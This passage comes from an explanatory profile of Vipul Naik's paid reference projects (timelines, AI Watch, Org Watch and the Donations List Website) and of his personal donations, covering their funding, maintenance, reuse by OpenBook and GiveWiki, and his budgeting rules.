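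The timelines of existential risk and nuclear risk cost double because the Future Fund's regranting programme paid for them. The Future Fund was a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and regranting let people outside the fund choose some of its grants. The fund also paid extra for timelines of transhumanism, utilitarianism and encyclopedias. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, but Naik lists the Future Fund as a payer until December 2023, presumably because the money came from a grant it had already made. Naik paid for the timeline of the FTX collapse himself.

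Rice wrote little of this material. He earned less than $2,700 of the $64,359 for timelines, and most of the rest seems to have gone to Sanchez. In 2023 Sanchez earned $9,644, including pay for data entry, out of $10,416 in listed payments to all workers. Rice maintained the site and sometimes reviewed pages. He earned $420 in 2023 for hosting, maintenance and improvements, on top of the hosting bills.

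The records show a page's size much better than its accuracy. In September 2022 Rice spent 55 minutes reviewing the timeline of existential risk, which had 287 rows when Sanchez finished it two months later. Fifty-five minutes was long enough to judge the structure and spot some obvious gaps, but too short to check most of the entries against their sources.

Wikipedia's administrators cannot delete the work on Rice's site, and Naik and Rice can choose subjects that might not qualify for a Wikipedia article. However, the pages no longer benefit from Wikipedia's huge readership or its volunteers. Naik had expected other people to improve the sponsored Wikipedia pages only rarely, but Sanchez later reported that outside editors were still expanding many of them.

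### AI Watch and Org Watch

Naik also pays for work on two of Rice's databases. AI Watch covers people and organisations working on AI safety, and Org Watch covers organisations more broadly. By June 2025 Rice had earned $500 for listed tasks on AI Watch and $1,795 for tasks on Org Watch. Those figures don't include pay for Sanchez, who does much of the data entry for Org Watch. In 2023 he spent 351 hours on it and earned $3,159, while Rice wrote code and answered his questions, often in sessions of a few minutes.

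## The Donations List Website and Naik's own giving

In January 2017 Naik began work on another public reference, the Donations List Website (DLW), a database of donations that anyone can search by donor, donee (the recipient) and cause. Naik maintains it with Rice, who has done almost all of his share as contract work. They take the data from grants published by foundations, including Gates, Ford, Hewlett and Open Philanthropy, and from donations that individuals disclose. Most of these individuals belong to effective altruism or nearby circles. They include Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

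### What the database holds

The best guide to the site is a tutorial that Rice, in *Donations List Website*, wrote for the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. A record has a donor, a donee and an amount. Most records also have a cause, and some name an "influencer", a person or organisation that led the donor to give. The same records appear on several kinds of page:

| Page | Contents | Example |
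|---|---|---|
| Main | All donations, by default for the top 30 donors, donees and causes | |
| Donor | Donations from one source | Open Philanthropy |
| Donee | Donations to one recipient | LessWrong |
| Donor–donee | Donations from one to the other, with documents that mention both | Open Philanthropy and MIRI |
| Influencer | Donations that one person or organisation prompted | GiveWell |

Readers can hide the foundations on the main page, which helps because their grants are much larger than individual donations. On most pages they can also filter by cause. The filter matches text, so typing "chicken" on Open Philanthropy's page brings up every grant with that word in its cause label. Rice admits that he and Naik chose the labels ad hoc and sometimes worded the same cause differently, so a search can miss donations.

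The Donations List Website's influencer page for GiveWell compares the money GiveWell claims to have moved with the amount that can be traced in donors' and recipients' own records. Many donors publish no records, so a gap between the two figures doesn't show that GiveWell exaggerates.

### Following the money to MIRI

DLW's donee page for MIRI shows who funds it, and the donor–donee page for Open Philanthropy lists each grant. MIRI's *Top Contributors* gives only a total for each donor, including $15,925,143 from Open Philanthropy and $5,411,216 from Buterin. MIRI names only donors of $5,000 or more who want recognition, out of 4,872 contributors in its history. Its totals also include matching funds that a donor's gift attracted, so they may differ from the sum of the gifts in DLW.

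Rice wanted to know whether Open Philanthropy's money also reached MIRI indirectly. He used DLW to look for organisations that had received money from Open Philanthropy and donated to MIRI. He then used Org Watch to look for MIRI donors who worked at organisations that Open Philanthropy funded.

An organisation that both gives and receives donations, such as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, has a separate DLW page for each role. By MIRI's count, the Initiative has given it $1,101,000. Tracing money through these pages produces only leads, because an organisation with several funders may have passed on another funder's money, and employees can spend their salaries as they like.

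### Keeping it up to date

Adding a funder can take some programming. Rice's notes in *public welfare foundation* describe how he collected one American foundation's grants. The foundation's website at first loaded the grants table in a way that made the data awkward to download. The foundation later changed the website, and in April 2019 Rice switched to a new method, in which one script copies the grants page by page into a spreadsheet file and another turns the file into database entries.

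The site covers some funders only partly, for similar reasons. The Gates Foundation reports some of its grants through an international register of aid, and those are easy to process, but the rest are hard to separate into individual grants. Rice also called the schedule for updating existing donors and donees "somewhat arbitrary".

He and Naik planned to launch the site properly by the end of December 2019. Naik made fewer updates in 2020 than he had hoped, and in September 2022 he still hoped to bring the site up to date the following year. Naik's donation history, which runs to 2023, describes the site as "preliminary, un-vetted".

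Others found the gaps when they reused the data. In January 2023, Rachel Weinberg and Austin Chen announced a simpler site for searching about 4,000 grants (*OpenBook*, 2023). They took most of the records from DLW but had to add the previous year's grants from three major funders, including Open Philanthropy. Readers of *OpenBook* soon noticed that the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Against Malaria Foundation each appeared under two names.

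A site that covers less is much easier to maintain. *EA Grants Database* uses only the figures that major funders publish, and a script updates it in seconds. Weinberg planned to spend no more than about three hours a month on OpenBook, and to leave out most of the small donations that Naik and Rice had gathered from people's blogs. Those donations are the DLW data that is hardest to find elsewhere and takes the most work to maintain.

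### Uses and doubts

A few readers of the tutorial had already found DLW useful. One used it to trace the original source of his funding, so he could be open about it with people outside effective altruism. Another, who mainly wanted to track Open Philanthropy, had paid $645 towards Rice's work on the site.

GiveWiki, a site that recommends projects to donors, used Naik's data to help rank AI safety projects for people who don't know the field. It ranks projects by their support from donors with good track records. GiveWiki calls Naik's data "one big source" for the ranking. It also imported grant lists from several large funders, and 36 donors supplied their own records. Together, these sources covered 220 donors and 88 projects.

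GiveWiki's *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023* explains its method for scoring projects. Evaluators first give projects credits for past work. Donors then earn a score for backing projects with many credits, and large or early donations count for more. A project's support score depends on the size and timing of its donations and on the donors' scores. The research organisation FAR AI and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance tied for first with 213 points. GiveWiki warned against reading much into the order, because 22 projects scored between 186 and 213.

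Missing donation records affected the results. AI Safety Events, which organises gatherings for researchers, received the second-most credits of the 21 projects evaluators rated, but GiveWiki left it out of the top recommendations because it lacked data on the project's donors. GiveWiki also considered adjusting for how much money each project still needed, but a project with poor records would then have seemed to need more than it did. More than fifty donors, with over $700,000 to give between them, said they wanted to follow the recommendations, but it is unclear how much they gave.

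One commenter on the tutorial thought DLW looked like "a huge amount of work" for a "somewhat uncertain impact". Rice came closest to defending the site when a different reader asked whom it was for, and he replied that people kept collecting such data for themselves. Ryan Carey had analysed Open Philanthropy's grants, and Michael Dickens had compiled a list of where some people donated in 2017, but neither had updated his work since February 2018. Rice thought that DLW, perhaps after some improvement, could cover all of this in one place and stay current. His examples show a small demand, but he and Naik have found keeping the site current the hardest part.

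In 2023, Weinberg arranged a $2,500 grant to Naik as a reward for work he had already done. She wrote in *Donations List Website (retroactive)* that she probably would not have built OpenBook if she had had to collect the data herself. This is the best evidence that DLW made something possible. She also gave two examples of the data changing people's minds. OpenBook had led Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, to publicly revise his opinion of a science blog, and Naik had given to the Animal Welfare Fund because the data suggested that it was the most neglected option. The second example is weaker because Naik maintains the database.

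Weinberg thought the only likely harm was that the site might take Naik away from something more valuable, which is close to the commenter's complaint. She also thought almost all the site's potential value would be lost unless somebody made the data easier to use and analysed it.

### Donations and contract work

Naik does not count payments for contract work as donations. Peter Hurford's published list of donations included some of these payments, under the name of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and Naik left them out of DLW. He argues that such a payment buys work that the payer directly controls, and notes that tax authorities generally don't treat it as a donation either.

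He applies the rule to himself, so his donation history shows nothing for 2014 to 2017, although he was spending heavily on contract work for much of that time. The rule is reasonable, because without it anyone with charitable aims could list a payroll as giving. It does mean that a list of Naik's donations leaves out most of what he has spent on understanding the causes he might support. He had spent about $175,000 on contract work by the end of 2021, while all his donations from 2014 to 2023 come to about $19,300:

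| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2018 | GiveWell, for its top charities | $2,000 |
| Dec 2018 | EA Donor Lottery, on Rice's behalf | $500 |
| Dec 2018 | MIRI, on Rice's behalf | $500 |
| Mar 2019 | EA Hotel | £3,200 ($4,306) |
| Dec 2019 | Free Migration Project | $3,000 |
| Oct 2021 | The Fangirl Verdict, a blog | $1,000 |
| Jan 2022 | Free Migration Project | $3,000 |
| Dec 2022 | Animal Welfare Fund | $5,000 |

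### Giving again

By 2014 Naik preferred saving money to donating it straight away, and from 2015 he spent much of his spare money on contract work. He started donating again in December 2018, when his income had risen and he was spending less on contract work. He chose to give $3,000, or $500 for each of the six years since his last donation. The total was about 1% of his after-tax income over that period.

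He let Rice direct $1,000 of it. Rice gave half to MIRI and put the other half into a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides where it all goes. A donor who puts $500 into a $500,000 pool has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning, and so directs $500 on average, the same as with an ordinary donation. The advantage is that only the winner needs to spend much time on research.

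For the other $2,000, Naik compared GiveWell's top charities with EA Funds, a group of funds whose managers choose grants on donors' behalf, and with various promising young organisations. He wrote that the information in DLW had given him "a sense of the landscape", but it seems mostly to have discouraged him from giving to the young organisations. He thought that some, such as AI Impacts and LessWrong, already had enough money, and he found no clear case for any of the newest ones. He wanted to watch EA Funds for longer, so he chose GiveWell by default.

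In March 2019, Naik gave £3,200 to the EA Hotel, which provided cheap or free accommodation in Blackpool, England, for people working on effective altruism projects. He later called his preliminary assessment of the donation "positive". The hotel has since become the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research, and GiveWiki's evaluators gave it the third-highest credits in 2023. One evaluator found its direct output unimpressive but thought its indirect benefits, which are hard to measure, were very good. This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show how much difference Naik's money made four years earlier. In December 2019, he donated to the Free Migration Project because he was on its board and felt he owed it $500 for each of six years.

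### A rule for the budget

Naik gave nothing in 2020, partly because he had no time to evaluate the options. From July 2021 he allowed himself to donate up to $1,000 a month, carrying forward anything unspent. He normally gave at least $1,000 at a time.

In a post that autumn, Naik explained how he would use the budget. His fallbacks were EA Funds and a similar fund at GiveWell. If he had millions of dollars to give away, he would search for something better and give the fallbacks whatever was left. Since he had much less, he would not search very hard, and would donate only when he found an opportunity that was urgent and likely to beat the fallbacks. He thought effective altruism was short of good uses for money more than of money itself, and if he was right, waiting to donate would do little harm. The movement's richest donors were getting richer, and the founders of FTX were about to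 start giving on a large scale.

The Free Migration Project met the test in January 2022. Foundations had promised it money that had not yet arrived, its staff had grown from one to three in two years, and donors had lost interest in immigration after Donald Trump left office. The most important evidence was the group's private finances, which Naik had seen as a board member and which showed him how much it needed the money. He could not have learned this from DLW, because a record of past donations does not show what another one would achieve.

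FTX collapsed that November. Naik had already planned to give $5,000 to the Animal Welfare Fund, and he asked on the EA Forum whether the collapse should change his plans. Nobody answered, so he went ahead. The fund is part of EA Funds, one of the fallbacks his 2021 rule had reserved for when he was much richer, yet it received more than half of what he gave from the budget. He stopped adding to the budget in March 2023, when he expected to earn less. By then he had set aside $20,000 and given away $9,000 of it. He kept the remaining $11,000 for later donations.

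### The case for legibility

The oddest donation on the list is the $1,000 he sent to kfangurl, the author of The Fangirl Verdict, who reviews mostly Korean television dramas. Naik justified it as support for legibility, or making the world easier to understand. He thinks many successful public projects rely on manipulative persuasion or shallow articles covered in advertisements. He admires people who resist this, including kfangurl, who organises her reviews so readers can choose how much detail they want.

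Naik argues for paying such people because someone known for free public work who needs an income often starts to write more for paying subscribers and less for everyone else. He doesn't object to subscriptions, and thinks the prospect of them encourages people to start writing. But he believes most of the value lies in what everybody can read, and that money without conditions makes it easier to keep producing it. Kfangurl had begun trying to earn a living from her blog after the pandemic reduced her other work, and Naik thought $1,000 would give her a few more weeks to find a way.

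Naik's argument is stronger for supporting free reviews than for putting this blog ahead of GiveWell's charities. He did not estimate the benefit to readers, although his rule required a donation to be likely to beat the fallbacks. He was not very confident that kfangurl needed the money, and he kept the donation small enough that he would not regret it if it proved useless. He called the final decision "sort-of-impulsive".
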